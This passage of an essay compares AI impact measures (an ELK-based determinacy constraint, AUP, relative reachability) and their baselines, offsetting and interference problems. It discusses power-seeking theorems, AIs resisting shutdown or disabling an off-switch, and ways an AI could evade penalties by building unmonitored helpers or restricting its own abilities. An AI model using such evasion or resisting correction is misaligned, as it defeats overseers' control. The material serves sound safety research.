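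Then Alice asks for the capital of France, and Bob replies "Paris". This time she has an explanation, which is that he learned the fact and is answering honestly. But if somebody has removed the part of his brain that stored the fact, and a machine now works out the answer and manipulates his neurons so that he says it, that explanation is wrong and a reporter that gives it has failed.

Narrow questions can therefore reveal machines that do Bob's thinking for him, but may not reveal machines that are mostly idle. Christiano and colleagues decide not to ask the AI about idle machines at all. To deal with the paperclip advertisement, they propose comparing a person's possible future selves, which might also detect the machines once they start to steer people's choices. Until then, "Is Bob alive?" has a clear answer, and the determinacy constraint allows the plan.

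AUP, by contrast, penalizes the AI as soon as the machines are in place, even if it never uses them, because AUP measures what the AI could do. An AI that can operate the machines could make Bob sign a contract or unlock a door, so every auxiliary goal that needs someone's cooperation becomes easier. Armstrong and Levinstein's long list of facts about the world might fail to register idle machines, since air pressure and share prices would stay the same. But AUP would not penalize them either if its auxiliary goals never involved people, or if somebody else controlled the machines.

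### The mirror-image dog

In an example from the online discussion of ELK, a robot surgeon rebuilds a pet dog as its mirror image. All its organs work and it seems healthy. But many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things on Earth generally use only one form of each. The reversed dog can't live on any food on the planet, so it starves. Even an autopsy would puzzle an owner who had never heard of handed molecules, because it would show nothing wrong.

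"Is the dog alive?" always has a clear answer, "yes" until she starves and "no" afterward, so the determinacy constraint allows the operation. If the designers add "Is the dog healthy?", the constraint forbids the operation because the answer depends on which reasonable sense of "healthy" is used. Her organs all work, but she can't live on the food available to her. If they instead add "Can she digest dog food?", the answer is a clear "no", so the constraint allows the operation and the owner has to reject it.

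Designers can't solve this by putting every useful question on the list. It's unclear whether a dog with a slight cough is "healthy", so if the list included that question, many ordinary homes would violate the constraint. The question about digestion is much more precise, but only someone who already suspected a problem with food would think to ask it.

Banning mirror images wouldn't help much either. Turning a dog around in its basket is harmless, and so is mirror-reversing a diamond, but mirror-reversing the dog kills it. We can't tell from geometry which changes matter, because that depends on what people value in a dog and in a diamond. A designer who banned mirror images would still need another rule for the next strange operation.

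AUP also allows the operation, because one altered dog makes almost no difference to what a robot surgeon can achieve, especially if the surgeon could reverse the dog again. An auxiliary goal such as walking this particular dog next month would help, but randomly chosen goals are unlikely to include one like it. Both constraints therefore allow an operation that the dog's owner would never have agreed to if she had understood it.

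### Why an impact measure might limit power

Turner and colleagues designed AUP partly to keep an AI from avoiding correction, which is why it penalizes gains in ability. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), investigates whether people can build capable agents that have limited impact and don't seek power, even before anyone knows how to align them fully. An AI with a badly chosen goal may have a reason to take people's resources or stop them from switching it off, because doing so helps with almost any goal, though it usually has no reason to hurt people as an end in itself. A large penalty for every gain in ability largely removes the AI's reason to take resources or prevent shutdown, and the designers don't have to describe each harm they want to prevent.

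The idea that power helps with almost any goal is much older than AUP. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, made it exact for worlds with a finite number of states. They define an agent's power in a state *s* by how well it could do on average across many goals:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) · average over *R* of [*V*_R(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *R* is a reward function, *V*_R(*s*) is the most reward the agent can expect when it starts from *s*, and *γ* is the factor by which the agent discounts each later step. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent doesn't choose where it starts. The factor in front puts the result on the same scale as the reward for a single step.

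For example, let each state's reward be a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is permanently shut down stays in one state, so its POWER is 1/2, the average of one random number. An agent that can settle in either of two states will choose the better one, so its POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. With nine states to choose from, its POWER is 9/10.

Turner and colleagues reorder rewards to show that most goals favour keeping options open. Suppose an agent must settle in one of 1,000 states, one of which is being switched off. Across all the ways of assigning 1,000 different rewards to these states, the highest reward falls on "off" in only one in every 1,000 assignments. In all the others, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward avoids being switched off. More generally, they prove that if one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another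 set plus something extra, most assignments favour the larger set under certain conditions.

By the same argument, the best Pac-Man player avoids the ghosts under most ways of scoring the game, because dying leads to a single final screen while surviving leaves thousands of possibilities. The argument also suggests that most goals give a robot a reason not to break a vase straight away, since an unbroken vase leaves more options. An agent's interest in its own options can therefore protect vases, but it also leads the agent to resist being switched off. AUP needs its penalty on gains because a penalty on losses would only strengthen that resistance.

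AUP is closely related to POWER. Its penalty adds up the size of the change in the AI's ability to achieve each auxiliary goal, and the average of these sizes is at least as large as the change in its average ability. An AI that keeps its penalty small therefore keeps its average ability at those goals almost constant. This average is an estimate of the AI's POWER from a sample of goals, except that it includes the reward for the present step, which POWER leaves out.

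The theorems describe only the best possible policies in worlds that the agent can observe completely, but real systems seldom find the best policy or observe everything. They also give every assignment of rewards equal weight, although designers try to pick good ones. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines how much such theorems bear on the likelihood that AI will soon endanger humanity.

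POWER measures only the agent's own abilities, which is the most important limit for this comparison. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but they do not know in general when one agent's power reduces another's. Supporters of the ELK plan can therefore accept the theorems and still hope that an AI will gain influence without taking it from people.

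### The plan that divides the constraints

Suppose an AI spends ten years trading and buys mines, factories and data centres from willing sellers. It deceives nobody, and people work, eat and see their doctors much as before. By the end, it could build almost anything. The determinacy constraint allows this plan because everyone who would have been clearly alive without the plan is still clearly alive.

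Suppose, for illustration, that every auxiliary goal is a project whose value falls by 5% for each year of waiting, and that without the resources the AI would have to spend ten years gathering them before it could start. Having them already makes each project worth 1/0.95¹⁰, or about 1.67 times as much. If we compare once, at the end, AUP's penalty is 0.67*λ*, or 6.7 points when *λ* is 10. AUP forbids the plan only because it counts gains as well as losses. A penalty that counts only losses, as relative reachability does, would be zero, because no project has become harder.

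The result changes if the AI is more patient. If the value of a project falls by only 0.1% a year, a ten-year head start is worth about 1%, and the penalty drops to 0.01*λ*. AUP measures what the AI could achieve if it did its best from now on, and a patient AI that can gather resources later can already achieve nearly as much as if it had them now. Turner and colleagues prove a related result: if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, their POWER differs by at most (1 − *γ*) times the range of possible rewards. This limit approaches zero as *γ* approaches 1.

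AUP is therefore more reliable against gains that doing nothing would make permanently impossible, such as escaping from people who are about to switch the AI off. But it still has to measure effects far enough into the future. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that has two steps in which to disable its off-switch, and whose only auxiliary goal is to stay on. With *γ* = 0.996, disabling the switch at once is worth 250. Waiting one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step, so the penalty for disabling it at once is only 1.

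If the measure instead compares where the agent would be after several steps of doing nothing, the difference is close to 250, because the waiting agent has been switched off by then. This explains why AUP failed the off-switch test when the agent learned without a model of the world, and passed when the agent could plan nine steps ahead. An AI whose designers mean to switch it off next year would need a measure that covers at least a year.

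### Helpers that the measure does not count

AUP measures what the AI itself could do, so an AI might avoid the penalty by giving power to something else. Armstrong (2020) shows how in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, using a robot that is rewarded for reaching a blue button. The only auxiliary goal is to reach a red button, and in the simplest case the penalty counts only gains compared with the robot never moving. The robot starts eight steps from the red button. A short corridor to the blue button passes close to the red one, while a long corridor stays well away from it.

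If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9 (a number chosen for illustration), the robot's ability to reach the red button is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, at the start. It would rise to 0.9 if the robot came within one step of the button. The short corridor therefore brings a penalty of up to 0.47 on each step, and the robot has to take the long one. But the parts for a second robot are nearby. If the first robot builds this helper and sends it down the short corridor, the first robot's distance from the red button does not change, so the helper reaches the blue button without any penalty.

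The designers could add the helper's abilities to the penalty only if the measure included a way to identify helpers. Armstrong points out that a boulder rolling down the corridor would also work, and it makes little sense to ask what a boulder could achieve if it tried to reach the red button. The same problem arises for a program that can only go straight ahead, since it differs little from a boulder.

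The trick works only if the first robot gives up control of the helper. If it could shout "go south!" and the helper would obey, the first robot could reach the red button through the helper, and the penalty would return. The trick also fails if the only way to the blue button runs over the red one, because sending the helper that way raises the auxiliary reward that the first robot can expect, even if it just stands and waits. Armstrong describes the trick as replacing a rule against having the power to do something with a weaker rule against doing it.

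Under the stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, even the weaker rule has no effect. The first robot programs its helper to stay still for two turns and then act without restriction. Those two turns keep the first robot's measured abilities unchanged while it finishes building. From then on the first robot does nothing, so there is no difference to penalize, whatever the helper does. Longer comparisons don't necessarily help. If they are calculated as though the first robot follows a policy it doesn't really follow, the first robot can program the helper to avoid triggering a penalty only when that policy is followed.

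A penalty on losses is harder to avoid in this way. If there is only one pair of legs and the first robot gives them to an independent helper, it can no longer reach the red button and is penalized for the loss. It could keep its ability by building a helper that obeys orders, but then the helper's abilities count as its own. Under the full AUP penalty, measured against never having acted, the robot needs a helper that it controls just enough. Armstrong compares this to keeping little cash in your pocket while carrying a bank card. With many auxiliary goals, such a helper would have to satisfy very many conditions at once, though a very capable AI would have many more ways to satisfy them.

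An AI may not need a helper, because AUP's penalty depends on what the AI could do in future, and the AI can lower it by restricting itself. If the robot locks its own steering so that it can't turn while walking, it can go straight past the red button without becoming more able to press it. Naiff and Goel add that an AI could persuade a person to act for it, which would be even harder to describe in advance.

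One possible repair is to drop the auxiliary goals and penalize the AI for becoming better at its own goal. The AI then gains less by hiding its abilities, because the penalty directly measures real improvement. But the penalty would no longer protect vases or anything else the AI doesn't need. The AI could also still build an independent helper and then do nothing, because doing nothing has no penalty.

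The determinacy constraint doesn't have this problem, because it applies to the resulting world, whoever caused it. If a helper puts somebody into an unclear condition and the predictor foresees it, the constraint forbids the plan. Naiff and Goel make the same point about Armstrong and Levinstein's list of facts. But an AI seeking power wouldn't need a helper to get around the determinacy constraint, since the constraint would allow it to gather the resources itself.

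### The case for gathering influence

Christiano and colleagues see an AI that gathers resources while daily life goes on as part of the solution. They want it to acquire "flexible influence" for people, which people could later use for whatever they decide they want. A reply in *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*, an online exchange about the Alignment Research Center's plans, describes a similar aim, that AI should give people the time, space and safety to work out what they want, while its actions in the world keep their options open.

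Christiano and colleagues' main reason is competition. If no AI could gain influence over the distant future, they would be happy for theirs to ignore it and focus on the near term. But a rival AI with other aims might gather resources that people would need later. They also think that careful people who want to live ordinary lives and change slowly should not become irrelevant just because others hand everything over to machines. According to the reply in the online exchange, people should likewise decide when and how AI enters their moral thinking, without having to rush to keep up.

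Christiano and colleagues do not think the AI would need to know what future people will want. Resources such as money and computing power are useful for many purposes, and a rival AI would also have to work out how to get them. Their proposed AI could use the same reasoning. Beyond that, it would only need to understand what keeps people safe and that people would be unhappy to lose control. The plan also assumes that keeping people safe and fairly happy is easy compared with the rest of the AI's work. If it is hard, leaving daily life untouched may hold the AI back so much that a less careful rival wins.

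They see a danger in judging the AI's success by how satisfied future people are. Making money in a competitive economy is hard, and manipulating people into being pleased with whatever the AI has done might be much easier. They would therefore have people in one possible future judge another, with the AI answering their questions about it. People whom the AI had manipulated would then not judge their own world.

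It also matters whom the AI gathers influence for. A participant in the online exchange worries that some people want to hurt others to get ahead and would resist any attempt to change this. An AI that faithfully gathered resources for such a person would make that person more dangerous. The determinacy constraint would allow this, since each victim could still be clearly alive or clearly dead.

### The case against it

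Supporters of AUP can reply that if an AI has gathered enough power, people can't correct it when they discover a mistake. If the AI has grown no more powerful than it would have by doing nothing, people can still switch it off without first having to understand its plans or trust a reporter.

The ELK plan relies much more on the reporter. Suppose one AI will hand over its mines and factories when people ask, while another will keep them. The two could behave identically for the first ten years, with no difference in anyone's daily life. Christiano and colleagues want the reporter to answer questions about the outside world, not about what the AI is trying to do or whether it is lying, so they don't intend it to answer questions like "Are you gathering this for us?"

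People can ask about later events instead, such as whether the AI gives up the mines when the owners ask for them in year 12. That question has a definite answer in each predicted future. But an AI that hands over the mines in year 12 might still take them back in year 30, so people would have to ask about every occasion that mattered. They would also have to ask early, because a truthful answer may come too late to help once the AI is powerful enough.

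AUP avoids this dependence on good questions, but it restrains a helpful AI as much as a harmful one. Suppose people have entrusted factories to an AI, and a rival AI is about to take half of them. If the first AI does nothing, it loses those factories and becomes less able to achieve most goals. Defending them would leave it more able to achieve those goals than doing nothing would, so AUP penalizes the defence as a gain in power.

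## Does each constraint need a baseline, and can one be specified?

The penalty for defending the factories comes from a comparison with a world where the AI stood by. If the AI defends them, nobody observes that world, so the designers have to describe it in advance and the AI has to predict it.

Let *s*ₜ be the state after *t* steps, and let *I*(*s*) be the state one step after *s* if the AI does nothing. The three usual baselines are then:

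- *Starting state*: *b*ₜ = *s*₀
- *Inaction*: *b*ₜ = *I*ᵗ(*s*₀), the result of doing nothing *t* times in a row from the start
- *Stepwise inaction*: *b*ₜ = *I*(*s*ₜ₋₁), the result of doing nothing just once, after everything the AI has done so far

### Other people's changes

The starting state is the easiest baseline to specify, because it requires no prediction. It works well where the AI is the only source of change. Elsewhere it leads to interference, in which the AI stops changes caused by people or nature because they count as deviations. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna gave the example of an AI with a reason to take away someone's sandwich, because eating it would use up options.

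Both inaction baselines remove this reason, because the person eats the sandwich in the baseline too. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues measured the effect in their sushi restaurant. Agents with a bonus for future tasks and no baseline took the dish off the belt in every episode when they calculated the bonus exactly, and an average of 0.64 times per episode when a neural network estimated it. With an inaction baseline, these figures fell to 0 and 0.05.

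A baseline is harder to specify when chance events are involved. Suppose the customer comes in on only one day in ten. On those days the AI should let the customer eat, and on the others it should leave the dish alone. If the baseline is an average over all days, an AI could lock the customer out every time, drop the dish on one day in ten, and match the average exactly. Krakovna tentatively proposed comparing each run with a baseline run that uses the same random numbers, so that the customer comes in during both runs or neither. A simulator can do this, but nobody can rerun a real day with the same chance events, and Krakovna called the remedy unsatisfying.

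### A world that has drifted away

The inaction baseline gets harder to use the longer the AI runs. If an AI has managed a port for ten years, in a town that would have emptied had the port closed, the baseline is now an abandoned town. Every shop and school still open counts as a deviation, which gives the AI a reason to undo its own work (offsetting). To calculate its penalty, the AI also has to guess what ten years of decline would have looked like.

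In a chaotic world the two courses of events diverge much sooner. Lindner and colleagues point out that this matters most when the world is sensitive to *typical* actions, the ones an agent needs for almost any task, such as moving around. If the world is sensitive only to something like firing a weapon, even a strong penalty hardly hinders the agent, because it seldom needs to do that. Describing the world more coarsely doesn't solve the problem, since even a coarse description would show a change in the weather.

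The stepwise baseline avoids the drift by resetting at every step. The port stays open in the baseline because it was open at the previous step.

### Doing nothing at the wheel

But doing nothing, even for a moment, can be disastrous. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any point would cause a crash. The agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the car would otherwise have ended up in a ditch. If the penalty also counts gains, as AUP's does, keeping the car on the road would count as a large deviation. The inaction baseline can have the same fault. Lindner and colleagues mention an AI that takes over from a human driver when the car is already travelling at speed in *s*₀.

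The obvious fix is to replace "do nothing" with a sensible policy, such as "follow the road". Experts could write one for each job, but Lindner and colleagues warn that this takes a lot of time and isn't always possible. In an online discussion of baselines, one participant suggested training a less capable policy and using that as the default. Another asked about comparing each action's result with the present state of the world. Someone replied that this would give an AI a strong reason to avoid being switched off. The AI is on now and could stay on, so letting people switch it off would look like an enormous loss.

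These proposals reflect a disagreement about what a baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues want it to represent a safe policy. Krakovna and colleagues want it to represent whatever happens by default, good or bad, because they use it to filter out effects that the AI didn't cause. On their view, if someone dies while the AI does nothing, the death isn't a side effect of the AI's actions. That is reasonable for an AI that was never switched on, but much less reasonable for one that is driving a car, because the passengers have stopped watching the road and are relying on it to steer. An AI with an ongoing job therefore needs a default that includes doing the job, and somebody has to specify what that involves.

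A gridworld can include a harmless "stay put" action, but real life often has no equivalent. Krakovna said on AXRP that this is one of the obstacles to using such measures in realistic settings. Switching the AI off is a clearer default, but if a hospital's AI is switched off during an operation, the outcome depends on who notices.

### Why Krakovna changed sides

In the 2019 version of their paper on relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues favored the stepwise baseline, which had done well in all their tests. A year later they recommended the inaction baseline. Krakovna explains the main reason in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020), using the example of a car on a straight road.

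The car has to accelerate to get anywhere, and then it keeps rolling unless the agent brakes. Further on there is a red light and a pedestrian crossing the road. A stepwise penalty can include this danger when the agent accelerates, if the penalty is based on a prediction of what would follow if the agent then did nothing. But the agent incurs this penalty whether or not it later stops. At the light, doing nothing means hitting the pedestrian, so driving on matches the stepwise baseline and incurs no penalty, while braking probably does. Under the inaction baseline, the car never left and the pedestrian is unhurt, so the agent has a reason to brake.

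Braking here offsets an effect of the agent's own earlier action. The stepwise baseline always removes the incentive for such offsetting, even when people would want it, as they would here. Krakovna therefore sees a tradeoff between penalizing delayed effects and preventing unwanted offsetting. She proposes using the inaction baseline and letting the task reward discourage unwanted offsetting.

The inaction baseline depends on how many steps have passed since the start, which conflicts with the standard reinforcement learning assumption that the current state contains everything relevant. Krakovna suggests picking one random moment from the predicted course of inaction and using it as the baseline throughout, or calculating a single penalty at the start for the agent's whole course of action. The second option would suit a planner like the one in the SmartVault, which already scores whole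 sequences of actions.

Not all researchers have followed her. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline because it penalizes each action only once and never penalizes doing nothing. Both points are true, but neither resolves the problem in the pedestrian case.

### Paying to have fewer options

Armstrong's *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* (2020) describes how all three baselines can make an agent inconsistent over time when the penalty measures what the agent could do. An agent is inconsistent over time if it would give up some reward now to restrict its own choices later. Armstrong again uses a robot whose goal is to reach a blue button and whose only auxiliary goal is to reach a red one. This time the robot starts seven steps from the red button. The short route to the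 blue button takes eight steps and passes within three steps of the red button, while the long route takes 46 steps and goes as far as 30 steps from it.

Suppose, for illustration, that the reward is 1, each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.95, and *λ* is 1. With the stepwise baseline, the penalty for each step is the size of the change in the robot's ability to reach the red button. On the short route this ability rises from 0.95⁷ to 0.95³ and then falls back to 0.95⁷, so the penalties add up to 2 × (0.95³ − 0.95⁷), or about 0.32.

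| Plan | Reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long route | 0.09 | 0.97 | −0.87 |
| Short route | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Disable turning south for 12 steps, then take the short route | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.43 |

The red button is south of the short route. With southward moves disabled for 12 steps, the robot needs at least 15 steps to reach the button from any position, so walking past doesn't change its ability to do so. The robot is penalized once, for disabling the moves, and still ends up better off. It had no reason to go south, so the restriction affects only what it could have done. The other two baselines compare the robot with one that stays seven steps from the button, and the real robot gains by ensuring that it can't reach the button in fewer than seven steps.

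One commenter replied that this can be good, because an agent that gives up general abilities to gain one narrow ability is doing roughly what the designers hoped for. That may be right if the restriction is real and lasting, but here it lasts 12 steps and mainly lowers the penalty.

### What the absolute version has to fix instead

The absolute version of the determinacy constraint has none of these problems, because it doesn't compare the result with any other course of events. For the car on the winding road, it rules out any plan that is too likely to leave a passenger in an unclear condition, and it doesn't matter what would happen if the AI let go of the wheel. (The designers may still want a fallback in case every plan fails the test.)

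However, the determinacy constraint requires a different choice, of a community and a date. Whether a question is determinate depends on its admissible sharpenings, which depend on how people use words. We should therefore write them as *S*(*q*, *C*, *T*), the sharpenings of question *q* that a community *C* accepts at a date *T*. Nobody seems to have published a rule for choosing *C* and *T*, so we construct the options below.

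The choice of *C* matters even within one country. Jahi McMath was clearly dead under California law and clearly alive under New Jersey law, so her case is determinate for each state but indeterminate for the two together. Pooling the sharpenings of many communities is cautious, since adding a sharpening never makes *D* larger, but it also gives every community something like a veto. If a small sect believes that a person dies when surgeons replace her heart, every heart transplant leads out of *D* under the pooled rule.

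Choosing *T* is just as awkward. Suppose the list includes "Has she seen a doctor this year?" By the usage of 1990, a video appointment is a borderline case, so a constraint with *T* fixed at 1990 would count against something patients now find ordinary. Letting *T* move with the calendar avoids this, but then the AI can change what the words mean. It could advertise scanning as a way to "live on" until most people called the resulting programs alive, and the plan to scan everyone would then stay inside *D*. We could instead use the meanings people would have had in 2040 without the AI, but that again requires an inaction baseline, this time for language.

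A fixed date is the safer of these choices, and it is less rigid than the starting-state baseline. It fixes the meanings of a few words but not the state of the world, so people can still eat sandwiches and build towns. But it needs a rule for adding people born later. A list of everyone alive today leaves out children born tomorrow, and a rule that adds "every new person" requires the AI to know what counts as a person.

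Christiano and colleagues in effect let the baseline date move. Their narrow questions are ones that already mean something to the person asking. The AI is supposed to handle the basics according to people's current moral views and leave harder questions to their later selves, who will use whatever concepts they have by then.

### What the relative version inherits

The relative version needs all these choices and also a baseline. With the starting state as the baseline, everyone who is clearly alive today must either stay clearly alive or become clearly dead, so the AI gains by stopping people from entering an unclear condition, even if they choose it. The inaction baseline can permit terrible plans because of drift that would have happened without the AI. If a company would have scanned half the town by year ten without the AI, the AI can scan that half itself without a penalty, even if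 the company never opened in the actual world. With the stepwise baseline, an AI that starts a slow scanning machine may incur a penalty when it presses the button, but it has no reason to stop the machine afterward, just as the car has no reason to stop at the light.

The relative version avoids Armstrong's problem in its original form. It measures how settled the protected questions are, so the AI doesn't lower the penalty merely by disabling some of its own actions.

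### The altered atmosphere

Christiano and colleagues discuss a different standard of comparison for dealing with subtle manipulation. Under their test for the paperclip advertisement, a viewer who came to love paperclips is suspect because most of her possible selves did not. This assumes that unusual results are bad. They then imagine that people need air of a certain composition and pressure, and that a slight change would drive them mad too slowly for an observer to tell anything was wrong. If the AI considers many possible atmospheres, people go mad in most of them, and the sane people in ordinary air are the unusual ones. By the same reasoning, the AI would conclude that madness is the right result of careful thought.

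Their solution keeps the presumption in favor of the usual result but lets a certain kind of argument override it. The situation most similar to the conditions people are adapted to is the most likely to turn out well, however rare it is among the possibilities. The AI doesn't need to know *why* different air would be harmful. Where it is unsure, it could shield people from some changes or agree with other AIs to make changes slowly. As before, they refuse to treat a situation as probably good just because it is the default, since manipulators may have shaped it.

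This gives us a reference class, a set of situations to which the AI compares each possible future. A counterfactual baseline is a single course of events, the actual one with the AI's action removed. The difference matters when somebody else is about to act. Suppose a rival AI is going to alter the air in a city tomorrow. Under the inaction baseline, the altered air is the default, and keeping the old air is a deviation. Under the reference class, the old air is the closer match to the conditions in which people have lived, no matter who would have changed it. The AI can work this out without predicting what would happen if it did nothing.

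Designers who use a reference class must still decide which people and which features of their lives to compare. The air pressure in La Paz, Bolivia, is about two-thirds of that at sea level, which suits the people who grew up there but makes many visitors ill. For most of history, people have also lived with smoky rooms and high infant mortality, which nobody wants an AI to preserve. These choices are difficult, but people can debate them using evidence from history and medicine, whereas nobody can check a prediction about a world that never happens.

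The same standard could help with the date *T*. The designers could let meanings change, but count a new meaning only if people arrived at it while living in conditions like those they are adapted to. A change in the meaning of "alive" that followed years of targeted advertising wouldn't count.

### When people blur a concept themselves

Suppose doctors invent a way to cool patients until the heart and brain stop, and to revive them a year later when a treatment is ready. While a patient is cold, her body and brain are inactive but her memories are intact, so the answer to "Is she alive?" is yes on only one of the three earlier sharpenings, and her score *V* falls from 1 to 0.33. A hundred volunteers have signed up, each with a weight of 1 in the penalty. An AI that runs the hospital's power supply could stop the project by cutting power to the freezers before anyone goes in.

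| Version of the constraint | The AI lets the project go ahead | The AI stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Relative, starting state | Penalty of 67 | No penalty |
| Relative, inaction | No penalty | No penalty |
| Relative, inaction, if the doctors needed the AI's earlier help | Penalty of 67 | No penalty |
| Absolute | Forbids | Allows |

The absolute version has an interference incentive as Krakovna and colleagues defined it in 2020, because the AI would prefer cutting the power to doing nothing even if it had no task. The relative version with an inaction baseline removes that incentive but doesn't protect the doctors either. It penalizes only losses of determinacy, so the AI could stop the project for any small advantage, such as a lower electricity bill. And if the doctors found the key chemical through a literature search the AI did for them, the baseline no longer includes the invention, because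 it wouldn't have happened if the AI had done nothing, and the AI again has a reason to interfere.

Christiano and colleagues would presumably want the AI to leave the decision to people, since their plan depends on people deciding for themselves how to change. The designers could add an exemption for unclear conditions that people enter knowingly and by choice. The AI would then have to tell a free choice from one that it, or somebody else, had talked people into. None of the versions in the table makes that distinction. Under the inaction baseline, doctors with willing volunteers and a rival AI that manipulates its victims are both part of what happens by default, while the absolute version forbids both because they lead out of *D*.

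### A grain at a time

If the designers let the baseline date move, small changes can add up. In Parfit's range of operations, replacing one more percent of a patient's cells never seems to turn her into somebody else. If each year's usage counts last year's patient as clearly the same woman, and the constraint checks only the latest operation, it will permit a hundred operations that together turn her into Greta Garbo. If the date is fixed and the constraint checks the whole history, it stops the series partway through, when there is no longer a definite answer to whether she is the same woman.

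Questions about history also help here. Christiano and colleagues imagine someone replacing a chair, one tiny piece at a time, within a minute. It may be unclear whether it is still the same chair, but it is plainly false that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it.

They accept a similar risk in their chain of future selves, where each self may make a small mistake in choosing the next. If one daily choice in a thousand went wrong, the chance of at least one mistake within a year would be about 31%. They reply that ordinary life carries the same risk, since people always shape who they will be tomorrow. But everyday mistakes vary in direction and may partly cancel out, while a planner that benefits from a particular mistake can push people toward it every day.

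## Can an AI satisfy either constraint by undoing its changes?

An AI is *offsetting* when it cancels its own earlier effects to reduce its penalty, as in the case of the port that would have closed without the AI. The standard example is a gridworld in which Krakovna and colleagues put a vase on a conveyor belt. The AI gets a reward for taking the vase off the belt, and the designers want it to leave the vase alone after that. But with some impact penalties, it collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

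### The vase on the belt

A vase on the belt is still whole, so the penalty has to look ahead to register that it will break. Krakovna and colleagues do this by predicting what would follow from a state if the AI did nothing more, and averaging over that future:

*RV*(*s*) = (1 − *γ*) · Σₖ *γ*ᵏ · *V*(*I*ᵏ(*s*))

Here *I*ᵏ(*s*) is the state after *k* more steps of doing nothing, and *V* is 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it breaks. If the vase will break in three steps and *γ* is 0.99, *RV* is only 1 − 0.99³, or about 0.03.

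To keep the arithmetic simple, we round these values to 0 and 1. The AI then receives a penalty of 1 on each step where the vase's predicted fate differs from its fate in the baseline.

| Step | Keeps the vase safe: inaction baseline | Keeps the vase safe: stepwise baseline | Puts it back: inaction baseline | Puts it back: stepwise baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: lifts the vase off | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
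| 2: leaves it, or puts it back | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 to 20: does nothing | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Total penalty* | 20 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| *Score, with the 50 points* | 30 | 49 | 49 | 48 |

Under the inaction baseline, the vase would have broken, so the AI keeps incurring a penalty for as long as the vase is safe. Putting it back avoids 19 penalty points. Under the stepwise baseline, the AI incurs a penalty only once for the rescue. After that, doing nothing means leaving the vase where it is, so putting it back adds another point.

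In the gridworld, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98 on a scale where 1 is ideal, so the penalty caused the offsetting. With the inaction baseline, every penalty that counted gains as well as losses led to offsetting. The penalties that clearly avoided it counted only losses and ignored delays. Under those penalties, rescuing the vase removed none of the AI's options, because it could put the vase back at any time, so it had no penalty to cancel.

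That exception doesn't cover every task. Suppose an AI earns reward for pulling up weeds. The weeds live in the baseline, and a dead weed is a permanent loss, so the AI gains by replanting the weeds it pulled before they die.

### The open door

Sometimes we want an AI to undo what it did. In a 2020 example from Krakovna and colleagues, an AI must open the front door of a house to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside.

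With the same simple measure, the penalties are the same as those in the table. Under the inaction baseline, the total penalty is 20 for leaving the door open and 1 for closing it. Under the stepwise baseline, it is 1 for leaving the door open and 2 for closing it. The inaction baseline therefore gives the right behaviour at the door and the wrong behaviour at the belt, while the stepwise baseline does the reverse. Adjusting *λ* can't help, because the two situations produce the same numbers.

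A stepwise AI might avoid the problem by moving the vase out of the draught before it opens the door. In an online discussion of AUP, someone objected that the method would treat building a nuclear reactor and then its safety features very differently from building the safety features first. A defender called this an advantage, since people might switch the AI off halfway. That reply works when a safe order exists, but some safe plans have to begin with a dangerous step, just as a surgeon has to make a cut before stitching it.

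Lindner and colleagues explain the difference between the belt and the door by whether the effect is a means to the task or a consequence of completing it. The open door is only a means of getting to the shop. The unbroken vase is a consequence of completing the task, and probably the reason somebody set it. Designers usually reward a sign of completion, such as the vase being off the belt, and can't list every good consequence. The consequences they leave out earn no reward, but the penalty still counts them as deviations.

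Krakovna's remedy, letting the task reward discourage unwanted offsetting, would mean rewarding the AI for every step that the vase is off the belt. If we spread the 50 points evenly over the 20 steps, keeping the vase off the belt throughout earns 50 − 20 = 30, while putting it back at step 2 earns 2.5 − 1 = 1.5.

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. First, a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the AI accept other side effects that come with the finished task. Second, many tasks have no finished state to reward. Third, an AI that keeps receiving reward has a reason to stay switched on. In our example, it gains 1.5 points per step after the penalty, so it would lose 15 points if it were switched off ten steps early. They concluded in 2021 that existing baselines either remove all offsetting or allow both kinds, and that the problem needed a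 new baseline.

### Consequences of the goal

Their own proposal uses a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The designers find the goal on the graph and follow the arrows out of it to identify the goal's effects. The AI must leave those effects alone but may undo its other effects.

The causal graph gives the right answer in both cases. In the belt case, the goal is "the vase is off the belt", and an arrow runs from it to "the vase is whole", so the AI must leave the vase whole. In the door case, the goal is "the AI is at the shop". The open door is a cause of both the AI reaching the shop and the vase breaking, so the AI may close the door.

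The proposal needs a causal graph of everything relevant, and Lindner and colleagues work it out only for tasks with a definite goal state. For tasks that earn reward bit by bit, they suggest starting from a related kind of diagram but leave the problem open. The rule would also stop the AI from undoing unwanted effects of reaching its goal. If the task is to fill a bath and the full bath leaks through the floor, the AI would not be allowed to fix the leak. The designers would have to mark which consequences they wanted, but the reason for using an impact measure was to avoid such lists.

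### Later attempts

Naiff and Goel still listed offsetting as a problem in 2023, but they thought the timescale might matter. An AI could plan for a limited period and compare the result with doing nothing for that period alone. It would then have a reason to close a door after going through it, but no reason to undo changes from ten years ago, which people may now rely on. They accept that some unwanted short-term offsetting would remain, and the vase on the belt is an example.

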